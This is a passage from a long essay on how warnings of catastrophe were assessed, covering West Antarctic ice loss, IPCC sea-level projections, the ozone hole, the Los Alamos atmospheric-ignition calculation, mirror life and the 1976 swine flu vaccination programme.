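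### Mercer's warning about West Antarctica

Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on rock below sea level, in places 2,500 metres below. At the coast the ice flows off the rock and floats, forming shelves hundreds of metres thick. A floating shelf already displaces its own weight of water, so the sea hardly rises when the shelf breaks up. But a shelf that presses against islands and the sides of a bay holds back the ice behind it. Mercer argued that the ice resting below sea level could survive only as long as the shelves did.

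He then estimated how much warming the shelves could withstand. Ice shelves did not seem to exist where the midsummer air was warmer than about 0 °C. At the edges of the two largest, the Ross and the Filchner-Ronne, the midsummer average was −4 to −5 °C, so about 5 °C of warming would bring them to the limit. The climate model, by Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, projected more than 10 °C of warming at latitude 80° south if carbon dioxide doubled. Mercer expected the doubling within about 50 years if fuel use kept growing at its recent rate, or about 200 years if it stayed level.

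He also cited a precedent from a warmer period about 125,000 years ago, when the sea stood several metres higher. He thought most of the extra water had come from West Antarctica. His proposed test was that, if a dangerous warming was beginning, the small ice shelves on the Antarctic Peninsula would break up first, starting with the northernmost.

The modelled part of the argument was no more certain than the rest. Manabe and Wetherald had told readers not to take their figures at face value, since their model had no seasons or ocean currents, and another modeller thought a fuller version might even show cooling. Mercer replied that nobody could tell whether the results of such models were too optimistic or too pessimistic. Other scientists expected Antarctic ice to take thousands of years to respond. Critics "assailed" Mercer's views at the time, according to a New York Times article quoted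 in Business Insider's *An Alarming Prediction About Antarctica Made In 1978 Is Coming True*.

Mercer's warning has held up well by the test he set. The ice shelf in Prince Gustav Channel, one of the northernmost, collapsed in 1995, and others on the Antarctic Peninsula followed. After the Larsen B shelf broke up in 2002, the glaciers behind it flowed several times faster, as expected if shelves hold ice back. Benn and Sugden (2021), in *West Antarctic ice sheet and CO2 greenhouse effect*, credit him with recognising that a little warming can start an irreversible retreat where ice rests far below sea level.

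He may still have overstated the danger. Carbon dioxide is now about 50% above its pre-industrial level, but the two great ice shelves are largely intact. Most of West Antarctica's ice loss today occurs around the Amundsen Sea, where warm water melts the ice from below. Later surveys lowered the estimate of possible sea-level rise from 5 metres to a little over 3, and simplified calculations suggest that much of the ice sheet will outlast this century.

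### The range of 18 to 59 centimetres

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, judged in 2001 that the West Antarctic ice sheet would be stable until 2100. While the IPCC was writing its next report, satellites showed glaciers there and in Greenland flowing faster than the ice-sheet models allowed.

Theorists had suspected for decades that a retreat of the West Antarctic ice sheet could sustain itself. Under much of the sheet, the rock slopes down towards the interior, so a retreating ice edge moves into deeper water, where the ice is thicker and flows out faster. In 2007 the mathematician Christian Schoof published a formula for a simple case with no ice shelf holding the sheet back. In this formula, the outflow rises with roughly the 4.75th power of the ice's thickness at the point where it begins to float,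 so ice that is 10% thicker there flows out about 1.6 times as fast by volume. The formula came too late for the IPCC report published that year, and forecasting ice loss along a real coastline still required much more work.

In its summary for policymakers, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres between the end of the twentieth century and the 2090s. It labelled these figures as excluding "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow" and explained that the published literature gave no basis for including such changes. It said that larger values were possible, but that it understood the process too poorly to give a best estimate or an upper bound.

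The sea-level range in IPCC (2007) included some of the recent acceleration in ice flow. It assumed that the extra flow would continue at the rate observed between 1993 and 2003, adding about 3.5 centimetres over the projection period. If the acceleration was instead a brief adjustment that would fade, the sea would rise about 2 centimetres less than the range indicated. If the flow increased in step with global temperature, the top of the range would go up by another 10 to 20 centimetres. The IPCC stressed that it could not say how likely any of the three assumptions was. The headline range therefore rested on one of three guesses, and the most worrying one appeared only in the text.

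Many readers took 59 centimetres to be the worst case. Newspapers reported that the IPCC had reduced its upper figure from 88 centimetres in 2001, and some presented this as good news. RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, showed why the comparison was wrong. The older figure included 18 centimetres for uncertainty about land ice. Another 5 centimetres came from projecting to 2100, about five years further than the new figure, and 3 came from using a wider statistical interval. Without these differences, the older figure was 62 centimetres, compared with 59. The IPCC's expectations had barely changed, and it had become less sure about the ice.

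Stefan Rahmstorf, who wrote the post, had belonged to the German delegation that discussed the summary in Paris. The delegation proposed removing the constant-flow guess from the range, which would have lowered the numbers slightly but shown readers exactly what they covered and what they omitted. The proposal found no support. Rahmstorf also reckoned that faster ice flow could add 20 centimetres or more to the 59, and that the warmest scenarios could add about 15. That makes 94 centimetres, without allowing for the models' underestimate of the rise since 1961. He thought a planner could not rule out a rise of over a metre, though he did not predict one.

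A careful reader could have learned most of this from the IPCC's pages, but people repeated the number more widely than the explanation. Three years later, Pravettoni (2010), in *Global sea-level rise*, still wrote that according to the IPCC the sea "will vary from 18 cm to 59 cm by 2100", though he added that the models had not accounted for faster melting of the ice sheets.

### Why the authors gave no figure

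In 2001 the IPCC gave an upper limit for how fast West Antarctica might lose ice in the long term. In 2007 it dropped that limit and gave no projection for West Antarctica. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, traced the decision through interviews and IPCC documents. They found that the main cause was new evidence that the ice could change quickly, but they also blamed the way the IPCC had chosen and organised its writing teams.

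*Climate change prediction*, a 2013 paper by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, lists other approaches the IPCC could have taken. The panel could have used the existing ice models and warned readers about their faults, published several rough estimates side by side, or presented its figures as a probable lower bound. Instead, it calculated what it could calculate well, such as the expansion of warming seawater, and assumed that the extra ice flow would stay constant.

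The IPCC authors had good reasons for caution. Some experts thought the glaciers' acceleration might be temporary, in which case a projection based on ten years of data would have been badly wrong. The rough estimates were too new to have been reviewed by other scientists, and the IPCC relies on reviewed work. Several authors told Brysse and colleagues that they had made the best judgement they could with the information they had. *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, by the climatologist Curry (2012), reprints passages from the earlier study. They report that nobody interviewed mentioned pressure to reach a consensus, and the researchers allow that the authors may have been right not to force one.

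Even so, the authors could have admitted their disagreement and still published numbers. The IPCC did this elsewhere in the same report, presenting a wide spread of results for how much the earth warms when carbon dioxide doubles. A separate group of authors, working on the effects of climate change, expressed medium confidence that the ice sheets of Greenland and possibly West Antarctica would partly melt over centuries to millennia, raising sea level by 4 to 6 metres or more. Curry, a frequent critic of the IPCC, would also have preferred the full range of plausible outcomes, including back-of-the-envelope estimates. She thought leaving West Antarctica out was of little use to policymakers, whether including it would have raised the total or lowered it.

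### The 2021 report and the dispute over ice cliffs

Britain tried one remedy in 2009, when its official climate projections included an extra scenario for planners in which the sea rose by 0.93 to 1.9 metres by 2100. The scientists thought this scenario unlikely but attached no probability to it. Planners could use it to check whether they would be able to raise London's flood defences later, without paying for higher walls immediately.

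The IPCC took a similar approach in 2021. For very high emissions, it gave a likely range of 0.63 to 1.01 metres of sea level rise by 2100, where "likely" means at least a two-thirds chance. It also described a low-likelihood, high-impact case in which ice shelves disintegrate early and the ice behind them collapses. In that case, it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150, though it had low confidence in these figures. It drew the case as a dashed line on the summary's main graph of sea level, so that even a reader who looked only at the graph would see it.

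The highest figures depended partly on a mechanism that glaciologists dispute. In 2016 Robert DeConto and David Pollard published a model in which the loss of an ice shelf exposes a tall ice cliff. A cliff standing more than about 100 metres above the water is too heavy for the ice to support, so it collapses. The collapse exposes another cliff, possibly a taller one, and the retreat continues. In the model, this mechanism meant that Antarctica alone could add more than a metre to sea level by 2100. But nobody has seen a large ice sheet retreat in this way, and in 2019 another team found that the model could reproduce past sea levels without the mechanism. In 2021 DeConto and his colleagues published much lower estimates for this century.

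More recent work has further weakened the case for runaway cliff collapse this century. In 2024 Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues used three ice-sheet models to simulate Thwaites Glacier, one of the largest in West Antarctica, after the complete loss of its ice shelf. The cliffs did not start a runaway collapse before 2100, because the ice behind them flowed forward and thinned too quickly for them to stay tall enough. The glacier kept retreating by other means, and the result does not rule out cliff collapse in later centuries or elsewhere.

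In 2025 Naomi Ochwat and colleagues reported that Hektoria Glacier, on the Antarctic Peninsula, had lost about 8 kilometres of its length in two months at the end of 2022. They proposed that the glacier lay on a flat part of the seabed and had thinned until a long stretch of it floated and broke off almost at once. Some glaciologists doubt that the ice was resting on the seabed beforehand, and if it was already floating, the retreat was much less unusual. Hektoria is also far smaller than Thwaites. If Ochwat's team is right, though, ice can retreat very quickly without collapsing cliffs, and the dashed line may have been worth drawing even if the mechanism behind it is wrong.

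### A model of the ozone layer

The warning about the ozone layer came with equations from the start. Ozone is a form of oxygen, and a thin layer of it in the stratosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer and damage crops. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy some of it. CFCs react with almost nothing near the ground, so they survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere. There ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms, which react in two steps:

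Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again. It may destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction traps it in a harmless compound.

Chemists could measure the speed of each reaction in a laboratory, and modellers could combine dozens of them to calculate how much ozone would eventually disappear. The US National Academy of Sciences reviewed the results four times in eight years, assuming that CFC production would stay near its 1970s level.

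| Year of the review | Estimated eventual loss of ozone worldwide |
|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7% |
| 1979 | about 16% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

The estimates changed because chemists kept measuring the reactions more accurately. One reaction turned out to be far faster than they had thought, which raised the expected loss, and later corrections to the rates of other reactions lowered it. This is how modelling should work, and by Cowen's standard Molina and Rowland had done everything right. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, when the danger was only a prediction. But by 1984 the best models indicated that the problem was small and slow, and governments had less reason to hurry to reach an international agreement.

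### The hole over Antarctica

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published measurements from Halley, a research station on the Antarctic coast. For years the ozone overhead in October had averaged about 300 Dobson units, the standard measure of total ozone, but by 1984 it had fallen to about 200. A third of the ozone was disappearing each Antarctic spring, and the models had not predicted any such loss.

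A NASA satellite had recorded the low values too. Its software flagged readings below 180 units as probable errors because nobody had ever observed so little ozone. This was a reasonable way to screen for instrument faults, but it also flagged the real ozone loss. The scientists in charge had noticed the flagged readings and were still checking them when the British paper came out.

The models lacked chemistry that takes place on the surfaces of cloud particles. They treated the stratosphere as a mixture of gases, in which most of the chlorine soon ends up in two harmless compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. In the Antarctic winter, however, the air becomes cold enough for thin clouds to form. In 1986 Susan Solomon, Rowland and two colleagues proposed that the two compounds react with each other on the cloud particles:

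HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

This releases chlorine gas, which sunlight splits into single atoms when the sun returns in spring. The compounds that had made the models reassuring were therefore a store of chlorine that a cold surface could release. Chemists also found a second cycle, in which two molecules of ClO combine. Its speed depends on the square of the amount of ClO, so doubling the ClO quadruples the speed. This helps explain why the loss became so large within about a decade.

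Other scientists had proposed that winds were bringing up air with little ozone in it, or that the sun's activity was responsible. In August and September 1987 research aircraft flew into the hole from southern Chile to find out. They measured about a hundred times the usual amount of ClO, and ozone fell steeply where ClO rose steeply. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required large cuts in CFCs, while the flights were still going on. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates had relied on the models, which showed serious ozone losses if CFC production kept growing, rather than on the hole, which nobody had yet explained.

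The models were still useful, and their global estimate was plausible, since worldwide ozone loss peaked at about 5% in the early 1990s. But they were misleadingly reassuring about where the loss would occur and how suddenly. The Academy's reviewers gave ranges for their estimates, but those ranges reflected only uncertainty about the processes they knew of. Measuring reactions between gases more carefully would not have widened the ranges enough to cover reactions on ice.

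The IPCC knew in 2007 which process was missing from its models and named it beside its sea-level projection, so it could have corrected most of the misunderstanding by presenting the information differently. In 1984, nobody could have named the process missing from the ozone models. Their error came to light because British scientists had been measuring ozone at Halley since 1957 and carried on even though the models gave them no particular reason to. A rule that admits only modelled warnings would have admitted Molina and Rowland's but rejected the first reports of the ozone hole, which were measurements without an accepted explanation.

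### Whether scientists lean towards understatement

Brysse and colleagues think that the handling of ice in 2007 was part of a wider pattern, which they call "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one. If this is right, scientists will underestimate dangers more often than they exaggerate them. The tendency may be stronger in groups that have to agree on a text.

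As evidence, the paper cites comparisons of IPCC projections with later events. The 2001 report projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic sea ice shrank faster than the models had projected. No IPCC projection had included the carbon that thawing permafrost could release. But the IPCC's first report, in 1990, had projected too much warming, and the IPCC was slightly more forceful about hurricanes than a later group of experts.

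Fear of ridicule may add to the effect, and the paper gives an example from ozone research. In January 1992 NASA scientists found high levels of ClO over the Arctic, and in February they warned that a hole might open there in spring. Rather mild weather in late winter prevented the clouds from forming, and no hole appeared. The Washington Times accused the agency of creating panic for ideological reasons, and a NASA spokesman said it would issue no more press releases "until we have a complete story to tell". Arctic ozone did fall to a record low in 2011, after an unusually long cold spell. Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic hole, told the researchers in 2009 that the IPCC's authors had often privately expected worse outcomes than they published.

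That interview is better evidence for the hypothesis than the failed projections, because a projection can be too low without anyone having held back. The ozone estimates of 1984, for example, were low because chemists did not know about a reaction. The paper's comparisons also overlap heavily, and several concern the same rise in sea level over the same few years. The IPCC had warned that natural variation might account for about 1 millimetre a year of the rise between 1993 and 2003. That explanation is less convincing now that the sea has risen even faster, but one persistent gap in the ice models could have produced several of the errors the paper lists.

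A longer comparison only partly supports the hypothesis. In 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues examined an IPCC sea-level projection published in the mid-1990s, before satellites had recorded much of the rise. It implied that the sea would rise by about 8 centimetres over the following thirty years, and it rose by about 9. But the IPCC had underestimated the contribution from melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres.

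## Igniting the atmosphere and mirror life: two warnings that were investigated promptly

Mercer's warning about the Antarctic ice was not tested for decades, but physicists working on the American atomic bomb began checking a far worse danger almost as soon as one of them mentioned it. In 1942, when about eight of them were working together at Berkeley, California, Edward Teller asked what would happen to the air if an atomic bomb exploded in it.

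Teller and his colleagues had been thinking about a more powerful weapon, in which the heat of an atomic bomb would fuse nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and release energy. Air is mostly nitrogen, whose nuclei can also fuse and release energy. If the bomb fused enough of them, they might heat the surrounding air until its nuclei fused too, and the fire might spread around the world. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe, who was there, recalled the conversation. In Bethe's account, Teller had a mechanism and a question, but no calculation showing that the fire would spread.

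J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train from Berkeley to discuss the question with his superior, Arthur Compton, at Compton's holiday home on a lake in Michigan, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). Compton later recalled that they decided more experiments were necessary. Meanwhile, Bethe estimated how often two nitrogen nuclei, which repel each other because both carry a positive charge, would get close enough to fuse. He found this "incredibly unlikely", and he thought that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed.

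Bethe said in 1982, "I didn't believe it from the first minute." According to Nautilus, he added that in Oppenheimer's place he would not have bothered to make the trip. But Bethe was a leading expert on fusion, and his colleagues could not share his confidence until he had done the calculation. The check took only a train journey and some of Bethe's time, so it was worth doing even if the chance of disaster was tiny.

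### Energy gained and energy lost

At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to the physicist Emil Konopinski to study more fully. They seem to have written a report in 1943, but the public version dates from August 1946, a year after the first test. In it, Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the energy that very hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose.

When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they release up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), a unit that physicists use for the energy of single particles. The fragments collide with other nuclei and heat them. The nuclei pass some of this heat to the electrons, which give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes. The fire can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the X-rays carry it away. The three physicists therefore defined a safety factor:

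safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy production.

As long as this is greater than 1, the air cools and the fire goes out.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. In one version of the calculation, any two nuclei that touched would fuse, and each fusion would release the full 17.7 MeV. Even then, the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. The safety factor, which is the ratio of energy lost to energy supplied by fusion, fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees. An actual atomic explosion heats the air to a few million degrees.

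A bomb would also have to heat a large volume, or the fragments would escape the hot region before giving up their energy. The physicists considered a ball of air 57 metres in radius. Heating it to 10 MeV would take the energy from splitting every nucleus in about 1,500 tonnes of uranium or plutonium. The bomb in the first test, Trinity, split roughly one kilogram. In a still larger ball, the X-rays would collide with hot electrons on the way out and carry off even more of the electrons' energy.

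A calculation could largely settle the matter because the physicists needed only an upper limit that the true rate of fusion was very unlikely to exceed, and they could get one from the size of the nucleus. TEPCO's engineers had no comparable limit on where or how far a fault might slip.

The physicists still saw a remote chance that the air might burn in some more complicated way. Because their argument was complex and lacked good experimental support, they called further work "highly desirable". The need for this work grew as designers planned hydrogen bombs up to a thousand times more powerful than the first atomic bombs. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion of nitrogen and oxygen nuclei. For security reasons, nobody directly told the young scientists making the measurements why the government wanted them. They found that nitrogen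 nuclei fuse less readily than the 1946 calculation had assumed.

In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood asked what it would take to ignite the planet. They found that the nitrogen in the atmosphere would not ignite under any conditions. The oceans could burn only if they contained twenty times as much deuterium as they do, and even then igniting them would take a bomb of 20 million megatons, compared with about 50 megatons for the largest bomb ever tested.

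In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton had approved the Trinity test after a calculation put the odds of disaster slightly below a limit, which later writers give as either three in a million or one in three million. Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the air. The 1946 report contains no such probability, and it is hard to see how a comparison of two rates could produce one. If the report's assumptions are right, the air cannot burn, so any remaining probability has to come from doubt about those assumptions.

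### The reaction missing from Castle Bravo

Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, had this kind of doubt in March 1946, when the United States was preparing to explode an atomic bomb under water. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he worried that the bomb might start a fusion reaction in the sea. He argued that nobody has enough imagination to foresee everything that may happen in new territory. He gave the experts little to calculate, and he was wrong about the sea, but Los Alamos soon had an unforeseen result of the kind he meant.

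On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it released 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use the test as an example of a bad model built on a good theory. The designers understood the physics, but they had neglected a reaction involving lithium-7, a form of lithium in the bomb's fuel, and this reaction added a great deal of energy.

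Bravo's yield was almost twice the top of the predicted range. If the 1946 calculation had underestimated the energy from fusion by the same proportion, the safety factor of 1.6 would have fallen below 1. The atmosphere would still have been safe, because no bomb could heat enough air to the necessary temperature. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had also deliberately overstated the rate of fusion, whereas Bravo's designers were trying to predict the actual yield.

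However, a cautious figure for a known reaction does not protect against an unknown one, as the ozone modellers discovered. The 1946 team had partly allowed for this by looking for other reactions, such as those between nitrogen and the hydrogen in steam, and found none that would change the result.

### The chance that a reassuring argument is wrong

The usual way to report the safety of an experiment is to give the probability that it will cause a disaster. Ord and colleagues point out that such a figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

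P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The first term is the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second term is the same product for an unsound argument. An expert's report normally gives only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if the argument is sound.

Suppose a model puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the model is seriously flawed, in which case the risk is one in ten thousand. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million. The model's own estimate adds almost nothing to this, so the total risk is about a hundred times the model's figure. If the disaster would kill 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths rises from 8 to about 800, not counting future generations.

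The table changes one input at a time, and the risk given a flaw is always one in ten thousand.

| Risk according to the model | Chance of a flaw | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | about 1 in 900 million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10 |

The second row is plausible. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference on global catastrophic risks. In the table, those extra zeros make no difference to the total. A second independent argument does help, as the third row shows. If two independent arguments each have one chance in a thousand of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The case for the safety of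 the atmosphere gained such an argument when Bethe and his colleagues later found that an atomic bomb could barely ignite deuterium, which is much easier to burn than nitrogen. In the last row, the possibility of a flaw hardly matters because the model's own figure is already high.

The chance that the experts are wrong may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also examine a 1999 study of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. The study used an argument of about 30 steps to estimate that the chance of creating a form of matter that would consume the earth was less than two in a billion a year. If each step had one chance in 10,000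 of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the study after the collider had run for five years. The study had treated the earth's long survival as evidence of safety, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, the estimated risk came out even lower, so a flaw in a safety argument does not by itself show that there is a danger.

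The hardest number to supply is the risk of catastrophe if the model is wrong, because nobody can measure it. A critic might complain that the formula would prohibit everything, since no one can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster. This answer relies on a qualitative judgement. Teller's question about nitrogen deserved more attention than one about pencils because he could name a reaction that releases energy. Even when a formal model exists, people need an argument in words to judge how worried to be if the model is wrong.

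### The warning about mirror life

The biologists who warned about mirror life had no calculation like the one from Los Alamos to reassure them. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA and RNA from right-handed units. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one from existing life because it would have to reverse all these molecules at once.

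In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal Science that nobody should try. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, thought that the capability was probably at least a decade away. They concentrated on mirror bacteria, and their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Scientists may eventually be able to create a mirror bacterium.
2. It could grow outside the laboratory, because some nutrients have no handedness.
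3. Immune systems would often fail to detect or destroy it, because they recognise microbes by the shapes of their molecules.
4. It could therefore multiply inside people, animals and plants, and might kill them.
5. Viruses and many of the predators that normally keep bacteria in check could not attack it, so it could spread and persist in the wild.
6. Nobody could distribute treatments widely enough to stop it.

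The evidence is better for some steps than for others. For the third, experiments show that mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that the immune system displays to its own cells, and that they do not reliably trigger antibodies. But a bacterium is much more complicated than a protein, and no one has tested an immune system against a whole mirror organism. The second step has an obvious weakness, since a mirror bacterium would find less to eat than its ordinary relatives and might be outcompeted even if nothing hunted it. Adamala and colleagues acknowledge this but think freedom from predators might outweigh it in some places. They add that a mirror bacterium confined to a few ecosystems could still do unprecedented and irreversible harm.

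The argument is qualitative, though it draws on experiments and some quantities. The authors concluded that many natural environments contain enough nutrients without handedness for common bacteria to grow. In the Science article they gave no probability for any step or for the catastrophe, and wrote only that they could not rule it out. They also published a 299-page technical report, which The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* describes as built largely on existing experiments and established biological principles. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that the words "may" and "possible" appear in it hundreds of times. Even with this report, nobody knows how fast a mirror organism would spread or how deadly it would be. A fuller calculation would need rates of infection and growth for something that does not exist.

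"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" nevertheless recommended a restriction as well as an investigation. It called on funders and governments to stop work aimed at creating mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, as NASA's normal launch rules did before the Challenger call. Such a rule would stop a great deal of useful science if it were applied to every speculative danger, but the paper identified only modest benefits from mirror bacteria, most of which scientists can obtain in other ways. It proposed no new limits on research into mirror molecules for medicines, or on most work with synthetic cells.

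### Responses up to 2026

The authors asked other experts to look for mistakes. According to *Planetary Protection & Biosafety*, they planned meetings for 2025 in Paris, Manchester and Singapore to scrutinise the findings and discuss prevention. In October 2025, *A New Social Compact to Grapple with “Mirror Life”* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) commented on a further workshop about biosafety and biosecurity.

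After the warning about mirror life, RAND, an American research institute, set up a project through its European branch to assess how close science is to creating it. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* describes the project's methods, which combine interviews and technical assessments with a tabletop exercise and forecasts of how events might unfold over ten years. These methods should help governments judge when to act, but cannot show whether a mirror bacterium would survive in soil.

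In July 2026 RAND published a strategy for the United States to prevent the creation of mirror life. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND's researchers treat the experts' assessment as sufficient reason to plan now. They argue that governments cannot wait and adapt, because there may be few reliable early signs and it might already be too late to contain the organism once the first experiment succeeds. Their argument strongly supports acting before the organism exists if the danger is real, but it adds no evidence that the danger is real.

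The US government had already prohibited federal funding for seven categories of dangerous biological research in a policy released on 28 July 2026. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, reports that a footnote extends the prohibition to the creation of mirror organisms. Institutions that break the rules can lose funding and eligibility for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). Government departments have up to 120 days to issue detailed guidance.

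A footnote in a funding policy is still a limited response. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the policy, points out that the footnote does not ban privately funded work and that no government has passed a law against creating mirror life. Three days after the policy appeared, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet set out policy responses to mirror life and that few non-specialists had heard of it.

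Scientists disagree about whether to ban the research at this stage. One difficulty is deciding what to ban, because work on mirror molecules and synthetic cells has legitimate uses but may also bring mirror life closer. RAND found no established way to decide which of this research to restrict and which only to monitor. The wider American policy shows how a vague restriction can cause trouble. According to Huxiu, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight of dangerous research, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks it will discourage all research on infectious disease. Their objections concern the policy as a whole and do not show that the argument about mirror bacteria is wrong.

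### Why both warnings received attention

Teller raised his question among colleagues who included one of the world's leading experts on fusion, and Oppenheimer could take it directly to the man in charge. Those who signed the mirror-life warning included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, and several had wanted to make mirror cells themselves. Adamala and Glass recall in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they began working towards one in about 2018. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded a $3 million grant to design and build mirror cells, and some of the recipients later signed the warning.

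Most of the 38 scientists say they were sceptical at first. Their change of mind is evidence of the danger, because scientists seldom campaign against their own projects and are more likely to do so if the danger is real. But it should not be treated as 38 separate pieces of evidence, because they worked together on the same analysis and could share a mistake.

Rajan's standing as chief economist of the IMF and his clear explanation of the mechanism were not enough to get his warning investigated promptly. He was questioning a large and profitable industry, and regulators who looked into his warning would have had to examine banks that seemed to be doing well. In contrast, nobody was selling mirror bacteria, scientists could investigate the danger without creating the organism, by reading, calculating and arguing, and a restriction would mostly affect plans for the distant future. In 1942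 a restriction would have meant stopping the atomic bomb project in the middle of a war, but Bethe could examine the question while the work continued.

In both cases people decided to investigate before they had a full model. Investigating first mattered less in Teller's case, because he had the training to do Bethe's calculation himself. If Oppenheimer had demanded a calculation before listening, the delay would probably have been short. The biologists who warned about mirror life could not have met such a demand, because the most important numbers describe an organism that they do not want anyone to make.

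The response to mirror life was also slower than it looks when measured from 2024. Wired described mirror cells as a possible threat to humanity in 2010, nine years before the National Science Foundation paid for work towards them. Adamala and colleagues acknowledge that others had considered the dangers, but say that nobody had completed a thorough analysis. For more than a decade, the idea had a mechanism and would have taken few resources to investigate, but it lacked a group of prominent scientists willing to spend time on it.

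## False alarms: swine flu in 1976 and the famine and resource forecasts of around 1970

The warning about mirror life has cost very little so far. The US government spent much more in 1976, when it responded to a warning of a flu pandemic by vaccinating about 45 million people. The pandemic never came. Experts had no tested model of how the disease would spread, so an official who insisted on one would have blocked the programme.

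### The outbreak at Fort Dix

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with respiratory infections. One refused to go to hospital, joined an overnight march and died. Most of the men had an ordinary flu, but in February the Center for Disease Control (CDC) found swine flu in four of them, including the man who died. Blood tests suggested that the virus had infected at least 200 recruits and perhaps 500, so it was clearly spreading from person to person. Investigators found no such spread anywhere else in the world.

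The case for alarm relied mainly on precedent. Experts believed that a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about half a million Americans, and few people under 50 had antibodies to it. The virus also differed sharply from the flu then circulating, and the last two such changes, in 1957 and 1968, had each led to a pandemic. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne pointed out in the New York Times that pandemics had come in 1946, 1957 and 1968, eleven years apart, and warned on the basis of those two intervals that another was due soon. Krause (2006) recalls in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* that "the specter of 1918 loomed large" over the decision.

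On 10 March a committee of experts advised the CDC to have vaccine made and to plan how to give it. David Sencer, the CDC's director, then proposed that the government buy enough for the whole population, in a programme estimated to cost $134 million. President Gerald Ford announced the programme two weeks later.

Vaccination began in October, after the manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government accepted liability for any harm. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, recall that the programme vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. Doctors then began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause paralysis. By mid-December the CDC knew of 107 cases, six of them fatal. The rate was roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 among vaccinated people, compared with less than one in a million among unvaccinated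 people. Officials halted the programme on 16 December. The government later paid $83 million in compensation.

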